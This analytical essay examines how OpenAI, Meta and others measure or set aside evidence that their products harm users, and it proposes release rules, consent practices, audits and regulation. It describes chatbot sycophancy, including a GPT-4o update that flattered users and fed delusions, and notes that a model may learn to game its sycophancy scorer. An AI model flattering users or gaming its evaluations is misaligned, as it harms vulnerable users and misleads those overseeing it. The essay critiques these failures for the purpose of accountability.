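A narrow confidence interval on an A/B result shows only how precisely the company has measured what users like. If users like flattery, a good result is no evidence that the model doesn't flatter, even though it sounds stronger than a comment that the model "feels off".

Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 updates have a serious fault such as sycophancy. Expert testers sense something wrong with 30 of those 50, and also with 95 of the 950 sound ones. An update that worries them therefore has a 30 ÷ 125 = 24% chance of being faulty. Now suppose that in A/B tests users prefer the new version in 27 of the 30 faulty cases, because they like flattery, but in only 57 of the 95 sound ones. Of the 84 worrying updates that users prefer, 27 are faulty, so a favourable A/B test raises the probability of a fault from 24% to about 32%.

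These figures are invented, but a company that kept a record of its testers' warnings could replace them with its own. They also show why testers shouldn't have an absolute veto. About three-quarters of the updates they doubted (95 of 125) were sound, and cancelling all of them would deprive users of improvements. A short delay does much less harm. If holding an update back for two weeks costs the company 1 unit and releasing a faulty one costs 10, a 32% chance of a fault makes the expected cost of release 3.2 units. The delay is worthwhile as long as it is likely to reveal whether the update is faulty.

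A vague warning is most useful for deciding what to measure next. In a matter of days, OpenAI could have had HH and the current model each answer a few hundred ordinary requests, then asked people who didn't know which model wrote which answer to mark undeserved praise.

### Rules for a release

After the rollback, OpenAI committed to treating problems with a model's personality and behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence is only qualitative. A company could make such a promise harder to abandon under pressure by adopting rules like these.

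1. Before the test begins, list the outcomes that can block a release and set a limit for each. Better ratings or return rates can't buy back a breach. Sycophancy needs more than one limit. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) tested several chatbot personas and found that a persona's readiness to change a correct answer under pressure didn't necessarily predict how generously it praised users' work.
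2. Require evidence that harm hasn't risen by more than the limit, and don't accept "we saw no significant increase" from a test too small to see one. If 0.15% of users normally show signs of emotional dependence, detecting a rise to 0.18% with 80% power takes about 290,000 people in each group.
3. Report results separately for heavy users, teenagers, new users and people who have shown signs of distress. Name the groups in advance to limit false alarms.
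4. Keep a random group on the old version for several months and survey both groups at the end, including people who have stopped using the product. Ask about sleep, friends and decisions they regret as well as satisfaction. OpenAI's promise to weigh long-term satisfaction doesn't go far enough, because people can be satisfied for months with a chatbot that is isolating them.
5. Test the combined update as well as its parts, and run the same checks on the version that the company would restore if the launch failed.
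6. When managers overrule a warning, have them write down what it was, why they rejected it and what evidence would prove them wrong. Someone whose bonus doesn't depend on growth should check a month later.

The last rule needs a reader outside the company, or it will be only paperwork. Georgetown Law (2025) proposes independent audits and public disclosure, among other measures, to reduce the risks of sycophancy. Following rules also takes time, and a company that updates its chatbot every few weeks can't wait months for each survey. It can release an update that passes the quick checks, continue the follow-up, and reverse the change if the later results are bad.

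### The case for giving users what they want

Users know things about their own lives that a tester can't. Someone who has been criticised all day may be right to want a kind reply, and a company that overrides such wishes is replacing the preferences of millions of people with those of a few employees. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour in about 10% of the user discussions it examined. One person who identified as a mental health professional defended ChatGPT's affirming style. But ChatGPT's praise convinced another user that a project would succeed, and the user felt foolish afterwards.

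Users also caught the April failure, after the company's tests had missed it and its managers had overruled the staff who sensed it. The failure is therefore not a reason to ignore what users say.

Users' objections to GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, are harder to judge. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic by scoring its replies for sycophancy and using the scores as a reward signal. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the main chat model scored 0.052 on an offline sycophancy test, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. If OpenAI used the same scorer in training and testing, some of the gain may come from the model learning to get better scores without becoming less sycophantic. But psychiatrists at Stanford who compared the two models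 also found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems.

Many users nevertheless found it cold. In October, Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues, and the company let customers choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". The same month, Turley told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had intended to retire GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, but kept it available until February 2026 (Silberling, 2026, *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*).

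Letting people choose a personality seems a good response. Someone who opens the settings and picks "friendly" is expressing a more considered preference than someone who taps a thumbs-up after a compliment, a distinction Kleinberg and colleagues would recognise. But the choice should affect only tone, since a chatbot can be warm and still tell a user that their business plan will fail, or that nobody is sending them secret messages. The growth target is more troubling, because a team that has to win back daily users can easily mistake a commercial problem for a complaint that the chatbot isn't kind enough.

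### Consent in live tests

People in an A/B test seldom know they are in one. The best-known dispute about this followed a 2014 paper by Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some of the positive or negative posts by friends in the News Feeds of 689,003 users. People who saw fewer positive posts then used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones. The largest effect was 0.02 SD, or roughly one emotional word in a thousand. The researchers pointed out that even so small an effect would add up across Facebook's users. But they measured word use, and people may write more negatively when their friends do without feeling any worse.

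The paper treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Cornell University's ethics board had decided that the project was outside its remit because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. After a public outcry, the journal published an expression of concern that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

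When Facebook believes a News Feed update is an improvement, it has a good defence for testing it without asking users. It changes the feed all the time without asking anyone, and trying a change on a few people first is safer than imposing it on everybody. But this is a poor defence of deliberately making some people's feeds gloomier to see what happens. An A/B test of a chatbot can begin as a test of an expected improvement and become a study of suspected harm. If testers have warned that a version encourages delusions, the company should ask for people's consent before giving it to more of them, keep teenagers out and decide in advance when to stop.

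After the April failure, OpenAI planned to let interested users opt in to an early "alpha" phase of some launches. This solves most of the consent problem, but enthusiasts who volunteer for unfinished software are unlikely to resemble the people most at risk. A company still needs to test ordinary updates on a random sample of users, but it can at least tell users plainly that it runs such tests and give them an easy way to refuse.

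### What OpenAI checks now

OpenAI's release process covers much more than it did in April 2025. In October 2025, OpenAI introduced test sets for emotional reliance and for signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. By November, it had made both part of its standard safety review before a release.

OpenAI's May *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes long conversations in which simulated users try to draw out bad replies about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. OpenAI also looked for a rise in undesirable replies on these subjects during live tests and didn't observe one. It gave no sample size, so readers can't tell how large a rise it could have missed. After the rollback, OpenAI had said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, but the card's safety section has no separate score for sycophancy. OpenAI may run these tests without publishing the results. September's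 *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model did better than its predecessor on deliberately difficult cases involving emotional reliance among under-18s.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that might well have caught HH. OpenAI takes recent conversations from users who allow this use of their data, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. Automated graders then count the bad replies. OpenAI recorded its predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking and made predictions for related models retrospectively. Its estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, and at worst by a factor of roughly 10. With a typical error, a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be estimated as 15 or about 7.

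Unwarranted praise is common enough for this method to measure, if someone tells the graders to look for it. But OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. In a product that handles a billion messages a day, a harm just below that limit could happen nearly 5,000 times a day. The method also generates only one new reply per conversation, so it can't show a delusion growing over three weeks.

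OpenAI already uses these forecasts in its safety reports. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicted that disallowed replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02% and that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. The company judged that the rise didn't materially change the model's risk. It used a lenient threshold for significance (p < 0.1) and didn't correct for testing many categories, so either change could be due to chance.

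All these checks score what the model writes. They would probably stop another HH, but they can't show whether people who used the new version for three months slept worse or saw less of their friends. OpenAI already assigns users to versions at random and has used questionnaires on loneliness and dependence in its own research, so it could find out by sending those questionnaires to users of both versions.

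## How companies have set evidence about their users aside

OpenAI's managers decide whether to send out such questionnaires, whether to act on the answers and whether to show them to anyone outside the company. Other technology companies have the same freedom. When companies set aside evidence about their users, they usually do it in one of four ways, and there can be a good reason for each.

| What the company did | Possible good reason | What would make the reason believable |
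|---|---|---|
| Didn't measure an effect | Nobody had thought of it, or measuring it would have invaded people's privacy | It started measuring soon after the first warning |
| Put other aims ahead of a finding | The evidence was weak, or acting on it would have hurt more people than it helped | It tested the proposed change on a few users |
| Stopped a study | The method had failed | It ran a better study |
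| Didn't publish the results | They were unreliable | It also held back favourable results of the same quality |

The best-documented cases come from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. AI systems rank what people see in their feeds on both social networks, and lawsuits have forced Meta to hand over the kind of internal research that chatbot companies mostly still keep private.

The credibility of each case depends partly on who describes it. A company rarely admits to a fault it doesn't have, but it chooses what to admit. Court documents show what employees wrote at the time, but lawyers picked the passages to win a case. Witnesses speak under oath and face questions from the other side. Unnamed employees can describe meetings that no court has examined, but readers can't judge their motives.

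### Effects nobody measured

The OpenAI employees who worried about Replika in 2020 had only forum posts and a few tests of the model as evidence. Employees argued in memos and on Slack about companionship and emotional manipulation, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Some thought it was risky to let Replika use OpenAI's technology, while others thought adults should be free to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its models for adult content.

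So OpenAI did respond to the warnings, but it didn't study its own users' emotional attachment until 2024, well over a year after ChatGPT came out. Gretchen Krueger, who raised concerns at the time, told the newspaper that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

The account of early 2025, when OpenAI wasn't searching conversations for distress, is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said on the record that the strange emails of March 2025 "got it on our radar" as behaviour the company hadn't seen before.

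OpenAI had already built classifiers for emotional conversations, as part of research it published that March, before Allan Brooks's delusions developed in May. When Adler later ran OpenAI's classifiers on the transcript, they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. Searching private chats for signs of illness is intrusive, but OpenAI was already searching them for fraud and foreign influence operations, so privacy can't fully explain why it didn't search for signs of illness too.

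Altman later said that "a very small percentage" of users in fragile mental states could have serious problems. Mental health professionals told The New York Times that this may understate the risk, since 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking. Neither figure measures how many people ChatGPT harmed, and Altman could still be right, because many people who are prone to delusions will use a chatbot without becoming delusional.

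By late 2025, OpenAI was searching ChatGPT messages for discussions of suicide and self-harm, and parents could get alerts if their children indicated plans to hurt themselves. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that has to search millions of messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones.

Even a larger team would struggle to read everything. By OpenAI's figures from October 2025, 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If each reader could review 500 conversations a week, OpenAI would need 2,400 readers to look at one conversation per person. A small team may be unable to help everyone in time, but it can review a random sample of several hundred such conversations, which is enough to estimate how often the system misjudges them and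 how many people the company is failing to help.

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) used leaked documents to show that OpenAI has people read ChatGPT users' prompts, including sensitive personal details, to improve its models. This makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that privacy rules out human review. The company couldn't simply move these readers to the safety team, though, because responding to a suicidal user takes different skills from improving a model.

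The alerts for parents also need checking from outside the system that sends them. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers both a report that the alerts had failed and OpenAI's first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. A count of alerts sent leaves out the ones that should have been sent but weren't. Finding those requires running test accounts or asking families whose children were in danger.

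Court documents suggest that Meta managers turned down proposed internal research on how social media affects teenagers' health, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*. The documents, made public in October 2026, also include a goal of getting academics to "disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who links social media to worsening mental health. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, had said of earlier documents in the litigation that the plaintiffs were cherry-picking quotes and that Meta had researched the issues that matter most.

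Meta's plan to discredit Haidt isn't evidence that he is right. Heer (2026) reports in *Meta Executives Met to ‘Get the Academic Community to Disavow’ Jonathan Haidt* that one executive hoped for a "take-down piece", apparently by the statistician Andrew Gelman. Gelman says nobody at Meta contacted him about Haidt, and Candice Odgers, a professor who has criticised Haidt's conclusions, says Meta never approached her to shape her public statements. Their criticisms deserve the same scrutiny as if Meta had never held the meeting.

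### Findings that lost to other aims

George Volichenko was a data scientist on Instagram's mental wellbeing team from April 2022 to February 2023. Stanciuc (2026), in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*, reports his testimony to a jury in Oakland, California, in August 2026. Instagram's "Take a Break" tool suggested a ten-minute pause once a session passed a set length, but users had to switch it on themselves. About 2 in every 1,000 teenage users used Instagram's features against excessive use. Fewer than 0.165% switched on "Take a Break" and then took the break.

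Suppose a million teenagers use the app and 50,000 of them use it compulsively. If 2,000 teenagers switch on the reminder, it reaches at most 4% of the compulsive users, and probably less, because some of the 2,000 will not be compulsive users.

Someone at Instagram proposed turning the reminder on for everyone and letting people opt out. Volichenko testified that managers refused because the change would hurt the app's core metrics. He described a fear that several levels of leadership would have to explain to their superiors why the numbers were falling.

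This is one employee's account of a decision with many participants, and reminders might have annoyed teenagers who used Instagram moderately. But managers wouldn't have expected use to fall much unless they thought the reminders would change people's behaviour. Testing them on a random sample of teenagers would have shown whether they helped the heavy users or just irritated everyone. To Vima's *Meta Underreported Teen Exposure to Graphic Content, Court Hears* (2026) reports that Meta's lawyer, Paul Schmidt, told the same jury that the company had developed tools for people who struggle with their use of social media, but that is a weak answer when almost no teenager used the tool.

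OpenAI also delayed a break reminder. After the trial with MIT, OpenAI's safety researchers suggested encouraging people in very long sessions to take a break. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed. The researchers weren't sure how hard to push, and the suggestion lapsed. ChatGPT began showing reminders on 4 August 2025, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025). By then, the trial's results had been out for more than four months, and there had been reports of serious harm to users.

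The sceptics were right that the trial's link between heavy use and loneliness was only a correlation. But a reminder costs little, is easy to remove and is easy to test in an experiment. With about 6,300 heavy users in each group, OpenAI could have detected an effect on loneliness as small as 0.05 standard deviations. That April, within weeks of the study, the company also released its flattering GPT-4o update, largely because users liked it. It accepted this weak evidence of benefit even though some staff considered the study too weak to act on.

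On the day ChatGPT's break reminders began, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said that the company cares less about time spent than about whether people did what they came to do. OpenAI also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. Someone who takes a break at midnight can still return the next day, so the reminders were less likely to lower OpenAI's preferred measure than Instagram's.

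Altman announced OpenAI's plan for erotic conversations in October 2025, hours after the company had introduced a council of outside experts on wellbeing. OpenAI told The New York Times that it would ask the council how erotica might affect users. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the members unanimously opposed the plan at a briefing the following January, after OpenAI had told them that it meant to go ahead. They feared that it would encourage emotional dependence and that children would get around the age checks.

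OpenAI's age checks had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults, which would be 12 million of the roughly 100 million under-18s who used ChatGPT each week. Employees also worried about compulsive use and about chatbots displacing real relationships. In early March 2026, OpenAI postponed the launch indefinitely. It said that it wanted to put other products first and that internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed, but that the feature was still coming. The council may have influenced the delay, or the faulty age checks alone may have caused it.

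The council's advice was unanimous, but it was a prediction and could be wrong. Altman's argument that OpenAI is not the "moral police" has some force for adults who choose erotic chat, but none for children whom the system mistakes for adults. OpenAI could have tested the prediction about dependence in a small trial with consenting adults. It would have been better to do this before deciding to launch, since OpenAI had set up the council to advise on such questions.

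### The study that Meta stopped

In Project Mercury, Meta worked with the survey company Nielsen to find out what happens when people stop using Facebook. Reuters' *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram* (2025) dates the project to 2020, though Meta began planning it in 2019. According to an internal document, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves less with others.

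This account comes from *Plaintiffs’ Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment*, a brief that lawyers for US school districts filed in November 2025. It draws on documents Meta had to hand over. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), the lawyers allege that Meta called off further work and told staff that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings. One staff researcher insisted the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that keeping quiet would look like tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes.

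Stone replied that the study had found only that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it. According to Legal Reader's *Lawsuit* (2025), he said that Meta had designed the research to overcome such expectations, had begun with a pilot to test the design, and had stopped because the design didn't work.

The objection is serious because people who give up Facebook know they have done so. Suppose 30% of participants expect to feel better and so report a 2-point improvement on a scale with a standard deviation of 10, while everyone else's scores stay the same. The average would improve by 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points, or 0.06 SD, even if leaving Facebook had no effect.

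That is as large as the effect in the biggest experiment of this kind. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025) reports two trials that academics ran with Meta before the 2020 US election. People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 SD better on a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for only the first week. For Instagram, the improvement was 0.041 SD. Giving the control group a short break reduces the problem of expectations but does not remove it, as in the trial that took away AI assistants.

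*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) reported an earlier experiment, run independently of Meta, in which people's wellbeing improved a little when they left Facebook. Stone himself cited public deactivation studies that showed the same pattern. This agreement makes it unlikely that Mercury's result was due to chance. But the studies share a weakness, so their agreement can't show whether people felt better because they had left Facebook or because they expected to feel better.

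Stone's explanation also assumes that the participants' beliefs were wrong. If Facebook makes some people unhappy, many of them will have noticed, and they will feel better when they leave. So the largest improvement being among people who thought Facebook was bad for them would fit both explanations.

Meta was unusually well placed to distinguish the effects of changing its app from the effects of people's expectations. It could have asked people what they expected, then changed something they were less likely to notice, such as how often the app sent notifications. It could then have measured their mood in a survey that seemed unrelated. People would have had to agree beforehand to take part in research that didn't reveal every change. If mood improved even among people who hadn't noticed any difference, expectations could not explain the improvement.

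Meta also needed a larger study. Detecting an effect of 0.06 SD takes about 4,400 people in each of two equal groups (15.7 ÷ 0.06²), and a smaller pilot would tend to exaggerate any effect detected. Meta therefore had good reasons to improve the research before treating the result as final, but those reasons don't explain why it kept the result private. METR, by contrast, published its second experiment with programmers even though it considered the estimates unreliable, and explained what had gone wrong.

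The plaintiffs also allege that, despite this research, Meta told Congress it couldn't quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. Mercury contradicts that statement only if it included enough teenage girls to estimate the effect on them. A study of adults who stopped using Facebook for a week would provide little evidence about how Instagram affects 14-year-olds. In the 2020 trials, women under 25 accounted for most of the Instagram effect, but that analysis was exploratory.

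### Results the public didn't see

OpenAI's economists complained about a more general reluctance to publish. Four unnamed sources told WIRED that the company had become hesitant to publish research on AI's negative effects, such as the jobs it might replace. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left in September 2025. He wrote in a farewell message that the team faced a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. At least one other team member had also left.

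OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the scope of the team's work, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that OpenAI's chief economist reports to the head of global affairs, whose job includes protecting the company's reputation. The economists did publish a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. If that figure relies on workers' own estimates, it has the same weakness as the estimates made by the programmers METR studied.

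The sources don't identify a finished study that OpenAI suppressed, so outsiders can't judge whether research was held back because it was poor. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI and left in 2024, described a more ordinary obstacle to his own work. He wrote that he found it hard to publish on the topics he cared about because so many people reviewed the company's publications from so many angles.

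Selective publication can mislead people even if every published study is honest. Suppose a company runs ten studies of equal size. Five find that its product improves wellbeing by 0.1 SD and five find that it worsens it by the same amount, so the average effect is zero. If the company publishes all the favourable studies and one of the others, readers will calculate:

(5 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.1) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.07 SD

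They will conclude that the product does some good, and a closer reading of the six studies won't correct the mistake.

A single survey can also support two very different summaries. At the Oakland trial, California's lawyer used internal research to argue that Meta knew it was harming teenagers. Schmidt acknowledged that in one document, one in five teenagers said Instagram made them feel worse, but pointed out that 41% said it made them feel better and 41% said it had no effect. Both lawyers described the survey correctly. At that rate, 2 million teenagers in a group of 10 million would feel worse, however many others felt better. The survey doesn't establish that Instagram caused either feeling.

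The court also heard an allegation that at least 100 times as many teenagers saw graphic content as Meta had reported. A gap that large can come from measuring the share of views instead of the share of teenagers. Suppose 0.05% of the posts people view are graphic and a teenager views 200 posts a week. If the graphic posts are scattered at random, the teenager's chance of seeing at least one that week is 1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%, which is 190 times the share of views. A company that published only the 0.05% would be accurate, but it would leave out the chance that a teenager sees graphic content, which is what most parents want to know.

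### What the courts decided

In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. The jury set penalties of $375 million. In August, a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, mostly for treating young people, according to the Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). Meta said the claims misrepresented the facts and promised to appeal.

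In the Oakland case, by contrast, a federal judge refused Meta's request to decide in its favour without a trial. Twenty-nine states had sued the company in 2023, and the judge held in *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that there was enough in dispute for a jury to hear. Neither side had identified the particular statements that supposedly deceived the public, so the judge made no finding about them. On the eve of the trial, the California Attorney General accused Meta in *Ahead of Opening Statements, Attorney General Bonta Lays Out Case Against Meta* (2026) of knowing that its product was dangerous and lying about it.

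Meta settled in the second week of the trial. Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that the deal covers claims by 47 states. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, count 52 attorneys general, including those of US territories and the District of Columbia. Meta guaranteed $12 billion and will owe about $5 billion more only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap take on comparable obligations. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, and no jury decided whether the allegations were true.

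A company might settle because it expects to lose on the evidence, or because losing would be so expensive. Meta had said in a filing that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion. Legal experts thought this unlikely, if not impossible, but even a 1% chance of such a penalty would be an expected loss of $14 billion, more than the guaranteed payment. The settlement is therefore poor evidence about what Instagram does to teenagers. The documents and testimony that came out before it are better evidence, regardless of who would have won.

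Much less internal evidence has become public from Character.AI, Google and xAI. Parents whose children had died or harmed themselves sued Character.AI, and several also sued Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders. Google said it had played no part in designing or managing Character.AI's models. The companies agreed to settle several of these cases in January 2026, which again left the allegations undecided. Character.AI had already responded to outside pressure by announcing that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats.

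### When companies published bad news

Companies have sometimes published unfavourable results without being required to. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published both of their studies in March 2025, including the finding that the heaviest users of ChatGPT fared worst. OpenAI also published its account of the failed GPT-4o update and its estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis or suicidal intent. Anthropic published evidence that users gave higher-than-average ratings to conversations in which Claude might have distorted their view of reality.

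Publishing also lets researchers correct people who read too much into a result. In MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, Cathy Fang, who helped run the ChatGPT trial, said the team was wary of people concluding that more use would necessarily do harm. A company that fears such misunderstandings can publish the caveats with the data.

Meta's collaboration with academics on the 2020 election is the strongest evidence in its favour. The company allowed an experiment that could have shown, and did show, that people were happier without its products. But Just Security's *The Meta Studies* questioned whether the collaboration was a new model for research on platforms. In a letter to Meta, US Senator Edward Markey called the collaboration an important step but complained that the company then appeared to change its mind about transparency. Outsiders who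 depend on a company's permission can lose their access when its priorities change.

A company may still be right to discount a study if the sample was tiny, the participants guessed the purpose, or the result was for one of 50 outcomes the researchers tested. A fair check is whether managers would have publicised a favourable result from the same study. If they would have, they can't reasonably call the method worthless because the result was unfavourable.

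How strong the evidence has to be also depends on the action it is meant to justify. A correlation from one trial is a good enough reason to test a break reminder, but a poor reason to withdraw a chatbot that millions of people find useful.

### Remedies and their limits

Preregistration would have helped to settle the argument over Project Mercury. Meta could have filed a dated plan with an independent registry, stating how it would test for expectation effects and what result would end the research. Outsiders could then have checked whether the pilot failed that test or whether Meta adopted expectation effects as an explanation after seeing the results. Such a plan should also include a date for publishing the findings, whatever they are.

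Technology companies run too many product tests to register them all, but they could register every study that measures an outcome such as loneliness, sleep or dependence. Managers who fear a study's results could still choose not to propose it, and the registry would have no record of it. Registration also does little good if nobody follows up when results go unreported.

Outside assessors can look for those gaps. Under the Meta settlement, the company and a committee of attorneys general will choose an independent auditor with access to staff, raw data and internal documents. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but otherwise the company doesn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so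 parents are unlikely to see the data.

The auditor mainly checks whether Meta makes the changes it agreed to, which include limits on teenagers' daily and night-time use. Full compliance wouldn't show that teenagers sleep better. Meta could test whether they do by introducing some of the changes to teenagers in a random order, where the settlement's deadlines allow, and surveying those who have the changes and those who don't yet.

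An assessor with the right to publish would be more useful to the public. The contract could let the company remove private information and genuine trade secrets, but not conclusions. It could also limit how long the company can delay a report. Someone other than the company should choose the assessor's questions. Otherwise the company could have experts examine its model's coding errors but not its effects on lonely users.

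Assessors also need employees who are willing to talk to them. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and to work with outside experts as they used to. The three are one side of an employment dispute, and they worked on model safety rather than users' wellbeing. But auditors can't ask to see a study they don't know exists, and often only employees can tell them about it.

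Outside researchers could check more if they had access to the company's data. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a legal route to data from very large online platforms and search engines, which is more secure than access that depends on a company's invitation. Legislators wrote the Act with social networks and search engines in mind, so it covers a chatbot only if regulators treat the chatbot as one of these services. Even then, researchers would need a way to invite users to take surveys, because logs alone leave out too much.

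California has come closer to requiring measurement with SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that took effect in January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users and publish details of it. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From July 2027, they must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts.

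The number of referrals is hard to interpret. If it rises from 10,000 to 20,000, a larger share of users may be in crisis, the product may have more users, or its classifier may have become better at detecting crises. A company could also lower the number by making the classifier less sensitive. Regulators would also need to know the number of users and the classifier's error rates. The law doesn't require operators to find out whether their products make people lonely or dependent, or whether the people they referred got any help.

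The US Federal Trade Commission can demand information from companies without first accusing them of anything. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor the negative effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The companies were Alphabet (Google's owner), Character.AI's parent company, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Such an order can uncover unpublished studies only if a company has run them, and the commission has to protect trade secrets in anything it publishes.

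The lawsuits against Meta may make this last problem worse. Meta's internal research gave the states some of their best evidence, and a cautious lawyer at another company could conclude that it is safer not to do such research. A legal duty to measure would remove that advantage, because avoiding the research would break the law. Regulators would have to specify the outcomes, the sample and the publication date, because a company could meet a requirement for only an "assessment of wellbeing" by surveying its happiest customers once.
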